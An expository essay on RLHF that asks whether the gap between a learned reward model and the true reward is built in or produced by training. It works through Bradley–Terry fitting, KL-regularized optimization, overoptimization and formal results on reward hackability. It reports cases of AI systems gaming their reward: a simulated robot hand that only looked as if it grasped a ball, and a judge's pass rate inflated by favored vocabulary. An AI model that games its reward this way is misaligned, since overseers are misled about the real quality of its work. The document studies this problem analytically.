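# Whether the gap between learned and true reward in RLHF is definitional or produced by training

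## How RLHF learns a reward, and the two views of its gap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly for the language models behind chat assistants, where most people can tell a better answer from a worse one even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Having people judge every output generated during training would cost too much, so a second model learns to predict their judgments and gives each output a score. This score is the learned reward, r̂. It stands in for the true reward, r*, which is the score an output would get if the score measured exactly what the designers or users want.

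As training pushes a language model toward outputs with a high learned reward r̂, the outputs often improve for a while and then get worse, even though r̂ keeps rising. Researchers disagree about why. Some think it follows from using any stand-in for the true reward. Others blame limited data, rater mistakes and overly strong training, all of which developers could in principle address.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

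RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good answers. The first step is to collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains why raters compare answers instead of scoring them. A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still choose confidently between two answers. Confident raters can still disagree with each other, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

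In the second step developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It assumes that each answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

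Because the formula contains only differences, the comparisons never fix a zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities. Zhao draws the practical moral that a raw score from a reward model is no absolute measure of quality, and that developers should judge the model by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen. On that test there is usually room for error. Coste and colleagues trained reward models on answers to some 46,000 prompts, and the models matched 60 to 75% of the held-out labels. (In one version of the data the team had flipped a quarter of the labels on purpose, to imitate disagreement among raters.)

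The third step trains the language model against r̂. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training aims to maximize

E[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average learned reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref. The penalty is β times the KL distance, which averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from π. This distance is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors answers that are rare under π_ref.

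This objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives for a single prompt. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation attaches a multiplier λ to that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r̂(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Everything except r̂(y) and the log ratio is the same for all answers. Rearranging gives log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r̂(y)/β + constant, and taking exponentials gives

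π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)

The optimal policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. In an invented example with two answers, the starting model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2. The optimal policy then gives B about 23% of the time when β = 2, 45% when β = 1, and 86% when β = 0.5.

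A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute this distribution directly, so developers approximate it. They often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and makes many small updates to the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the formula above for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model, so that one round of training on comparisons replaces both the second and the third step. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy's probabilities imply one, and Zhao notes that overoptimization is still possible. Best-of-n is simpler and involves no further training. The system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest r̂.

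### The gap and overoptimization

In RLHF, the learned reward r̂ differs from the true reward r*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a "proxy gap" for each prompt and output as the true reward minus the learned one. This gap exists as soon as the reward model does, before any policy has trained on it.

The other fact is that training can lead to overoptimization, which Coste and colleagues describe as a phase in which the policy keeps improving by the learned reward while it starts to get worse by the true one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

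The two-answer case shows how a gap between learned and true reward can lead to a decline in true reward. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and B has a true reward of 0. The average learned reward rises from 0.2 under the starting model to 0.9 at β = 1 and 1.7 at β = 0.5, while the average true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.55 and then to 0.14. The reward model's error, scoring B above A, is the same throughout, but the size of the loss depends on how strongly training optimizes the learned reward.

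A gap can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple example in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant. Every output's score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so choosing by the learned reward works as well as choosing by the true one. In the formula for the optimal policy, the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor and cancels out. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so r̂ and r* will almost certainly differ numerically, and that difference alone isn't very informative. The gap starts to matter when the two rewards rank outputs differently, which is how Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward.

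A score can also rise while quality stays the same, a case between a harmless gap and an outright decline. Wahi reports an example from a production system in which a revised prompt, with no retraining, raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change.

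### Built in, or produced by training

Wang and colleagues state the construction view in its broadest form. People want many things from an answer, including truthfulness, tone and safety, and a reward model compresses them into one number. Some outputs of very different quality therefore get the same score, as a valid proof and a fabricated argument may. Strong training then moves the policy toward whichever is easier to produce. They therefore call reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended quality, "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

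Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to prove something similar. They base their model on a 1991 economics result by Holmström and Milgrom about employees who neglect tasks their employer cannot easily measure. In the model, an AI system has limited effort to divide among N aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N. Training raises the reward for the evaluated aspects, so the system shifts effort toward them, and the overall result falls short of the best it could have achieved with the same effort. Wang and Huang call this outcome "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They assume only that the system behaves as if it were maximizing something, not that it literally does so.

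That phrase is stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows a shortfall relative to an ideal allocation of effort, but a model can miss that ideal and still be much better than it was before training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theoretical results on misspecified rewards cannot separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones when they measure distance from the optimum. They propose comparing against what would have happened with no AI system in place. For RLHF, the natural counterpart is the starting policy, and Wang and Huang's proposition does not settle whether true reward ever drops below the starting policy's level.

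Other versions of the construction view rest on different premises. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that any frozen target will fail for a sufficiently capable system, because optimization finds outputs that were not in the reward model's training data. Spizzirri writes that this "is not a bug in the reward model" and that better data will not remove it. The claim covers only frozen targets, and Spizzirri accepts that frequent retraining can keep the damage tolerable, at least for systems with limited autonomy. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) presents a theorem named "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability". The theorem assumes, among other things, that the reward depends only on the text a model writes and that the user cares only about the behavior the text leads to. These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion, and the theorem does not apply when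 the reward can depend on behavior.

None of these arguments rests on definitions alone, because each needs a policy under optimization as well as an imperfect score. Wahi raises a more basic objection to the compression argument, that a single number can carry the ordering a particular task needs. Compression becomes dangerous when it loses or gives the wrong weight to something the optimizer can then exploit.

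Supporters of the training view begin with the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, note that a reward "learned from the finite data" may not match human preferences. They attribute overoptimization to uncertainty about the reward and to the policy's drift toward answers unlike those in the data. In their example, three answers, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset is a single comparison in which a beat b. Under DPO, any policy that never outputs b and sometimes outputs a fits this comparison perfectly. Such a policy may give c half the time, because the data contain nothing about c. When Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer, the solution becomes a policy that always gives a.

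They also prove that, if the data cover the kinds of answers a rival policy gives, their algorithm's shortfall in true reward against that policy has a bound proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Four times the data therefore halves the bound. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) reaches the same rate under its own coverage condition and the assumption of a linear reward, but warns that the bound could understate the errors where real preferences are more complicated.

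Zhao is closer to this view than to the other, but does not fully accept it. Zhao writes that "Goodhart's law is not a theorem about every reward model", but keeps it as a useful warning that a score that tracks quality on the training data may stop tracking it on the outputs that strong optimization selects. Zhao's proposed remedies are better coverage, restraint and independent checks. But Zhao also thinks that human preferences are plural and partly ambiguous, and that no number of comparisons would change this.

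A third position, which the alignment researcher Alex Turner has defended, is that reward shapes a policy during training, but that this does not make reward what the finished policy optimizes. This position disputes the common view that a trained policy pursues reward.

### What would count for each view

The two views predict different results from removing a suspected cause of the gap. If training produces the gap, it should shrink when there are more comparisons, when they cover more kinds of answers, or when raters make fewer mistakes. None of these changes should affect the gap if it is part of the definition of a proxy. Overoptimization has to be measured separately, because optimizing r̂ less strongly can prevent the decline in true reward without changing the reward model's error.

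An error in the learned reward that persists with unlimited data may still have an ordinary cause, such as biased raters. The bound in Liu and colleagues assumes that labels come from the true reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the reward model can represent the true reward. But real labels come from raters, and if raters systematically prefer confident answers to correct ones, more comparisons will teach the reward model that preference more exactly. An error that persists with more data therefore supports the construction view only if it also persists when raters judge better.

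Coste and colleagues tested whether they could prevent the decline in true reward without changing the data. They used a large "gold" reward model's scores as the true reward and trained five smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They then scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, they saw no decline in the gold score up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With PPO, preventing the decline also required a small KL penalty, with β at 0.01. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2 when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and performance suffered. Since the ensemble prevented the decline without any added comparisons or corrected labels, the decline was not an inevitable result of imperfect data. However, the gold model is itself a neural network that outputs one number, so the experiment could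 not measure what is lost when human wishes are reduced to such a number.

The construction view also needs to make predictions that could turn out false. A stand-in differs from the thing it stands in for whatever the experiments show, and that fact implies nothing about how large the difference is or whether it does harm. Wang and Huang do make a testable prediction, that if the same base model is given more tools, its quality should fall further on the aspects nobody evaluates, but they leave the experiment to future work.

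## What a reward model is a proxy for

Arguments that the gap is built into RLHF often rely on the word "proxy", which writers use in three ways. A proxy can be anything people use in place of something else, in which case the word describes a role. It can also be an inaccurate version of something, or a target that does harm when someone optimizes it hard.

A learned reward is a proxy by definition only in the sense that it stands in for the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses "proxy" this way, for a learned score that fills in for a missing reward signal. A reward model with no errors would still fit that description. Whether r̂ is inaccurate, and whether optimizing it does harm, depends on the particular reward model and how developers use it.

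Calling a reward model a proxy can describe its role or its accuracy, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF is prone to overoptimization "because our reward signal is at best a proxy objective". Taken literally, this means the role alone would cause the harm. The book's online edition gives a better reason, which is that the score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. That is a claim about accuracy, but it still leaves open whether optimization does damage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how it could: a policy can exploit the regions where the reward model is inaccurate, and limited preference data makes this worse. This explanation depends on where the reward model's errors are and whether the policy reaches those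 regions.

### Stand-ins that are safe to optimize

If being a stand-in were enough to make a target unsafe, no stand-in would survive full optimization. One of the standard tools of machine learning does. Take a classifier that sorts inputs x into two groups, labeled +1 and −1. It outputs a number f(x), and the sign of that number is its guess. People care about how often the guess is wrong, which the zero-one loss measures: 1 for an error, 0 otherwise. This loss is awkward to minimize directly, so developers often minimize the hinge loss:

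max(0, 1 − y · f(x)), where y is the correct label

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use this pair of losses as an everyday example of a gap between a true objective and a proxy. Yet the gap is harmless when the classifier is free to output any number for any input. Suppose that a fraction q of the cases with input x have the label +1. For f between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss at x is

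q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2q)f

This is a straight line in f between −1 and 1, with its lowest point at f = 1 if q is above one half and at f = −1 if q is below. The loss never gets lower outside that range. The minimizer therefore always predicts the more common label, and no classifier has a lower error rate. With q = 0.7, the lowest hinge loss is 0.6, twice the error rate of 0.3 that it stands in for, but minimizing it still leads to the right decision.

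The guarantee depends on that freedom, and it can fail with the same loss function when the set of available classifiers is restricted. In an invented example, the classifier must have the form f(x) = w · x, where w is a single adjustable number. Nine of the ten training examples have x = 1 and the label +1, and the tenth has x = 20 and the label −1. Any positive w classifies nine of them correctly. But the total hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where it is 9.45, while every positive w gives more than 10. Minimizing the hinge loss produces a classifier that gets nine of the ten examples wrong, because raising w above −0.05 adds more loss at x = 20 than it removes from the other nine examples.

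A sound proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, is a clearer case. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the reward is the checker's acceptance, the reward matches what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the gap "can disappear" here, but add that not every reward used in mathematical training is so well aligned. Someone who wants a proof of an informal conjecture also needs the formal statement to correspond to it, and the checker does not test that.

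Both cases show that a stand-in isn't necessarily unsafe, but they don't show that any given reward model is safe. Mathematicians can prove what minimizing the hinge loss achieves, and the checker's soundness is part of its description, but for a reward model we have only a record of how well it predicted held-out labels. Its safety depends on where its errors are, and knowing what causes them helps us find them.

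### Three parts of the gap

A reward model learns from labels, which are themselves a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the learned reward as a proxy for the process that generates the labels, which in ordinary RLHF means the human raters. They treat the mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimization, which their experiments could not capture because a gold reward model supplied the labels. As an example, they cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

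The mismatch between reward model and labels has two causes of its own, so the whole gap has three parts. Write r_H for the rater-implied reward, the scores that the raters' own judgments express. Write r_∞ for the best fit, the scores that the same kind of reward model would reach with unlimited comparisons from the same raters. Then

r* − r̂ = (r* − r_H) + (r_H − r_∞) + (r_∞ − r̂)

The intermediate rewards cancel, so the equation holds whatever they are. The difference r* − r_H is rater error, which only better judgments would remove. The difference r_H − r_∞ is model misspecification, which arises when no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the raters' judgments. The remaining difference, r_∞ − r̂, is the error from finite data.

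In an invented example, answer A is correct but hesitant, answer B is confident but wrong, and A's true score is 2 points higher. Raters choose A only 62% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model cannot represent everything the raters respond to, so even with unlimited comparisons its best fit would score A 0.2 below B. Trained on the finite set that developers collected, it scores A 0.6 below B. The total gap of 2.6 is the sum of 1.5 from rater error, 0.7 from misspecification and 0.4 from finite data.

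The parts of the gap can be positive or negative, so they can offset each other. If a lucky sample had put the learned difference at +0.7, the total gap would be only 1.3 and the reward model would rank the two answers correctly. Unlimited comparisons would then move the learned difference to −0.2, widening the gap to 2.2 and reversing the ranking. So for a single pair of answers, removing one cause of the gap can widen it. An experiment on one suspected cause needs to average over many answers and several samples of data to show much about that cause.

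"Unlimited comparisons" also has to mean unlimited comparisons of every relevant kind of answer. In the three-answer example from Liu and colleagues, more comparisons of a with b would never have determined a score for c. Poor coverage therefore counts as a finite-data problem, however large the dataset. Coverage affects misspecification too, because a model that cannot fit everything will fit common cases at the expense of rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of data as part of the proxy. In their example, developers train and test a cow detector on pictures of cows in grassy fields. Even with the right loss function, the detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand.

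Theoretical papers often assume that one of these parts is zero. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines the true reward as the unknown function that determines the human's preferences, which makes rater error zero by definition. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* assumes that the true reward is linear, which removes misspecification because the rewards it considers are also linear. These simplifications are reasonable, but a theorem of this kind showing that the error vanishes as data accumulate covers only the finite-data part, and its "true reward" is closer to r_H than to r*.

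### Why optimization strength is not a fourth part

All three parts exist before any policy is trained on r̂. Optimization strength affects how often the policy produces each output, and so where the gap matters.

In the two-answer example from the previous section, the gap r* − r̂ stays at +1 for A and −2 for B. But its average over the policy's answers goes from 0.7 under the starting model to about −0.4 at β = 1 and −1.6 at β = 0.5, because B becomes more common. Some papers use "gap" for a quantity like this average. Gao and colleagues, for instance, treat the distance between proxy and gold scores after training as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the reward model. That quantity grows with optimization, so a reader who mistakes it for the difference between the two functions will conclude that training creates the error.

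However, optimization indirectly affects the gap when developers collect new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs and refit the reward model. Optimization changes which answers the raters see, and refitting on their comparisons changes r̂.

### What comparisons leave open

Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point for each prompt. A reward model could score every answer to a cooking question 5 points above every answer to a legal question, and no comparison would contradict it. The raw difference r* − r̂ therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a constant for each prompt. The calculation with answers A and B avoided this problem by using differences between answers to a single prompt. Gao and colleagues use a simpler convention to make different reward models comparable, shifting each model's scores so that the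 starting policy averages zero.

The constants cancel in the formula for the optimal policy, so they are not the errors that matter in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the advantage of an answer, which is its score minus the average score of the current policy's answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, so an error is dangerous when it flips the sign, making an answer that is worse than average by the true reward look better than average by the learned one. An error that doesn't change the sign can affect how fast the policy moves, but training still pushes that answer's probability in the right direction.

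The scale of the reward matters because doubling r̂ has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty β. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their frequencies determine the scale, since a 73% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1. But the gold model used by Gao and colleagues always preferred the higher-scoring answer, however small the margin, so its labels showed only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The researchers therefore rescaled the learned scores afterwards, using labels that reflected the gold model's confidence.

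### Whether a true reward exists

So far r* has stood for a definite function, and formal work on RLHF usually assumes that one exists. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the standard framework, in which a human has desires consistent with some reward function, and states that this framework departs from reality in several ways.

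In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) extend a theory of learned simulators to RLHF. They say that RLHF has no true reward, but they then measure the proxy against true human intent, which they write as a function R. They probably mean that developers have nothing to check a reward model against, whereas they can check a simulator against the physical world. That leaves open whether a correct score exists.

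Spizzirri makes the stronger claim that there are no right weights for combining values. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A content moderator, for example, has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and Spizzirri holds that no weighting settles every case without giving up something that matters. One technical response is to keep the values separate and rule out only those options that another option beats on every count. He replies that the system must still choose one of the remaining options, which brings the weighting back in.

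Disagreement between raters can produce a similar problem even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. The closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, which describes none of the raters. For such a group even r_H is undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining the rankings. Spizzirri objects that RLHF makes this choice by counting how many raters prefer each answer.

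Even when values are incommensurable, some pairs of answers can still be compared. People with very different priorities agree that a valid proof is better than a fabricated one when someone asks for a proof. Pluralism therefore implies only that the true ordering may be partial, with some pairs settled and others left open. A reward model has to assign a number to every answer, so it ranks the open pairs too. This becomes an error only if the model also gets a settled pair wrong.

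### The identification problem

Even if a person has a true reward function, an observer might be unable to find it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

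Any reward function fits any policy π under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows π mechanically. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and maximizes that reward perfectly. In the third, the person is penalized for doing what π does and always acts to minimize reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behavior and complexity almost unchanged, so a sensible account of someone's wishes is about as simple as its exact opposite.

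The result has limits, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some artificial languages the theorem is false. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and support this with evidence such as the variety of human biases. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. They do not deny that people have preferences. They note that people often agree about each other's irrationality, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

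RLHF asks people for judgments and trains on them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, it does not try to rationalize observed behavior. But a judgment is also behavior, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters choose better answers more often, with random mistakes. If raters pick a confident answer over a hesitant one 73% of the time, they may value confidence, or they may value correctness and mistake confidence for a sign of it. The comparisons are identical in both cases, but rater error is zero in the first and substantial in the second, so we cannot tell from the comparisons alone how much rater error contributes to the gap.

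To separate the two, a developer could show raters which answers were correct and ask again. This would only produce more behavioral data, and the developer would still have to assume that the better-informed judgment is the one to trust. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is normative and does not come from the data.

### Measuring a gap without a final answer about values

Developers can define a gap without settling whether values have one correct ordering, because r* can stand for considered judgment, meaning what people would conclude after checking the facts, hearing objections and taking their time. An ideal version is the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and particular judgments agree after each has been used to correct the other. Armstrong and Mindermann list it among the proposals that remain underdefined and disputed.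 For a narrower, practical version, developers could name a panel of specialists in advance, give them a day and a library for each pair of answers, and treat their verdicts as the standard. They could also judge answers by later results, such as whether the code in an answer still works after a year of use.

Each choice of standard gives the gap a definite size that developers can estimate on a sample. But different standards will give different gaps, and choosing between them is again a normative decision. Spizzirri anticipates this kind of reply. He considers the constructivist view that values are what a rational procedure would deliver, and objects that rival procedures disagree and that their results may change in a world that AI has altered. He grants that if objective moral facts exist, the problem becomes one of estimation, but says that this leaves open how anyone would know the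 estimate was right. He responds to the proposal of regular updates by arguing that new data can refresh the target without changing the concepts people use to express it. For example, "transparency" may come to mean two things once a system can write clear explanations that do not match its internal workings.

These objections are strong against any claim to have found the final standard. They matter less for the narrower question of whether a particular training run made answers worse by a standard the developers chose beforehand.

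Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid a single true reward. In their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, developers express what they want through many requirements, each with its own loss function, set of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard way of stating guarantees in learning theory.) For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to resemble human driving on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. Separate thresholds prevent a slightly better imitation of routine driving from making up for a dangerous failure, as it could in a single average score. The aim is to minimize the chance of violating a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements, including those the system never encountered in training.

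Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that developers can check this without examining every requirement. Suppose that a system violates more than 5% of the requirements by a margin of more than 0.1, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. By their formula, that system would have at most a 5% chance of passing every requirement in a test with 120 fresh requirements and 35 examples of each. The guarantee covers only the population of requirements being sampled, so if nobody thought to include honesty, a perfect result is no evidence of honesty. They leave open how to build a faithful population and when success on the training requirements will carry over to new ones.

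### What "definitional" means without a true reward

The gap between true and learned reward, r* − r̂, is defined only if a true reward r* exists. Without one, the gap cannot follow from the definition of a proxy, and overoptimization is also undefined because it is a decline in r*. A critic who holds that values have no correct scores therefore cannot also say that every learned reward must differ from the correct scores.

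The critic can still say that any reward model ranks pairs of answers that human values do not rank. This structural claim holds for any model that gives different answers different scores, however much data developers collect. But it would also hold for a reward model that got every settled pair right, meaning every pair that human values do rank, and training on that model need not produce any answer that people agree is worse. To show harm, the critic must show that the learned reward gets some settled pairs wrong and that the policy moves toward the worse answers. A partial ordering is enough to state both conditions, and whether they occur depends on the reward model and the training.

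## Whether every imperfect reward can be hacked

Supporters of the construction view can make their case without leaning on the word "proxy". The argument has three premises:

1. The learned reward r̂ is not equivalent to the true reward r*, which means that the two don't put all policies in the same order.
2. Whenever two rewards are not equivalent, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.
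3. Optimizing r̂ leads from the better policy in such a pair to the worse one, so true reward falls.

The third premise depends on what training does. The other two concern only the reward functions, so mathematics can largely settle them.

In practice r̂ is almost never equivalent to r*, although the example of the sound proof checker shows that this isn't true by definition. A reward model fitted to comparisons would have to get the scores of a vast number of possible answers into exactly the right relation to each other, which is extremely unlikely. But a reward that is only slightly off also fails to be equivalent, just as a badly wrong one does. So the argument depends on the second premise, that any difference produces a wrong ranking.

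### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Equivalent rewards meet this condition. Ties don't count as disagreement, so a reward that gives every policy the same value is unhackable with respect to any other reward. Such a reward is useless, though, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial. They wanted to know whether a reward could be neither equivalent to the true one nor trivial and still never reverse a ranking.

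Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the designer leaves out the kitchen and uses [1, 1, 0], the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, though it does produce ties. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom and uses [1, 0, 0], the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward gives 1 and 2.

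Ignoring differences in value also works in some cases and fails in others. With true values of [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that counts every room as 1 is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy can be hacked, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can safely omit. In this setting, the designer has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

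So some imperfect rewards are unhackable, at least for a robot that follows a fixed plan. The result changes if the robot can choose at random. Under the safe proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that always cleans the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the whole house on 40% of days and only the kitchen on the others has a true value of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 but a proxy value of only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The proxy therefore ranks the attic robot higher, even though its true value is lower.

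### Why randomizing exposes every error

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues gives the general result. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the larger set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if slightly changing the probabilities of any policy in it always gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, so the theorem establishes the second premise for all policies, except where rewards are trivial.

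The proof for a single prompt is short. A policy's value is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all answers y, so it is linear in the probabilities. If r* and r̂ are non-trivial and unhackable, some answer is best under both and some answer is worst under both. If a policy gives the best answer with probability λ and the worst answer otherwise, its value rises linearly with λ under either reward.

Now take any other answer y. At some probability α the mixture has the same true reward as y, and at some probability β it has the same learned reward as y. If α is smaller than β, every mixture with λ between them is better than y by the true reward and worse by the learned one. If α is larger, the reverse holds. Either way the pair is hackable. The only escape is for α and β to be equal for every answer, which means that

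r̂(y) = a · r*(y) + b, with a > 0

The learned reward must equal the true reward except for its scale and zero point. It must rank all the answers correctly and also keep the differences between their scores in the right proportion.

With many prompts, the constant b can differ between prompts, but the multiplier a has to be the same for all of them. Suppose a policy faces two equally common prompts, each with a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0, and the reward model matches these values except that it scores the good answer to the second prompt at 2. A policy that succeeds only on the first prompt has a true value of 0.5 and a learned value of 0.5. A policy that fails on the first prompt and succeeds 90% of the time on the second has a true value of 0.45 and a learned value of 0.9. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the learned value but lowers the true value,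 so the pair of rewards is hackable even though the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly.

Agents that act over many steps need a more general proof, because mixing two policies' actions at each step differs from picking one policy at the start and keeping it. An agent that flips a coin at every step in a hallway wanders, while one that flips a coin once walks to one end. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards. Because this sum is linear in the counts, policies of equal value lie on a flat surface. Each reward has one such surface passing through a given policy. If the two surfaces cross, the wedge between them contains policies that are better by one reward and worse by the other.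 Any open set containing the given policy includes part of that wedge, so unhackable rewards must have the same surfaces.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about errors in learned models of an environment, proves the same theorem in a different way. If some small change to a policy raises its value under one reward and lowers it under the other, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The paper proves that two non-trivial rewards with no such change anywhere in an open region of policies must be equivalent.

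This second proof helps with language models, which Theorem 1 doesn't strictly cover. There are far more possible answers than a network has parameters, so the network can't adjust every answer's probability independently, and the policies it can represent contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of policies without an open subset allow a safe imperfect reward and others don't. But the step forward and back works for network parameters too. A learned reward would be safe only if it and the true reward favored the same direction of change at every setting of the parameters, which there is no reason to expect of a reward model with errors.

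### A hackable reward with the right favorite

Suppose that three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that the reward model scores them 2, 1.1 and 0. The only error is that B's score is 0.1 too high. By the true reward, B is worth the same as a mixture with A half the time and C half the time. By the learned reward, it is worth the same as a mixture with A 55% of the time. Any mixture between these two is enough to show that the rewards are hackable:

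| Policy | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| A 52% of the time, C 48% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.1 |
| Always A | 2 | 2 |

The true reward ranks the mixture above always giving B, while the learned reward ranks it below. Yet A is the best answer under both rewards, so a policy that maximizes r̂ completely also maximizes r*. The two rewards also rank every pair of single answers the same way, so r̂ is not misspecified under the definition that Wang and colleagues use.

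The possible damage is also small. The learned value of any policy is its true value plus 0.1 times the probability of B, so switching from any policy to one with a higher learned value lowers true reward by less than 0.1, if at all. The theorem does not distinguish this reward model from one that scores C above A.

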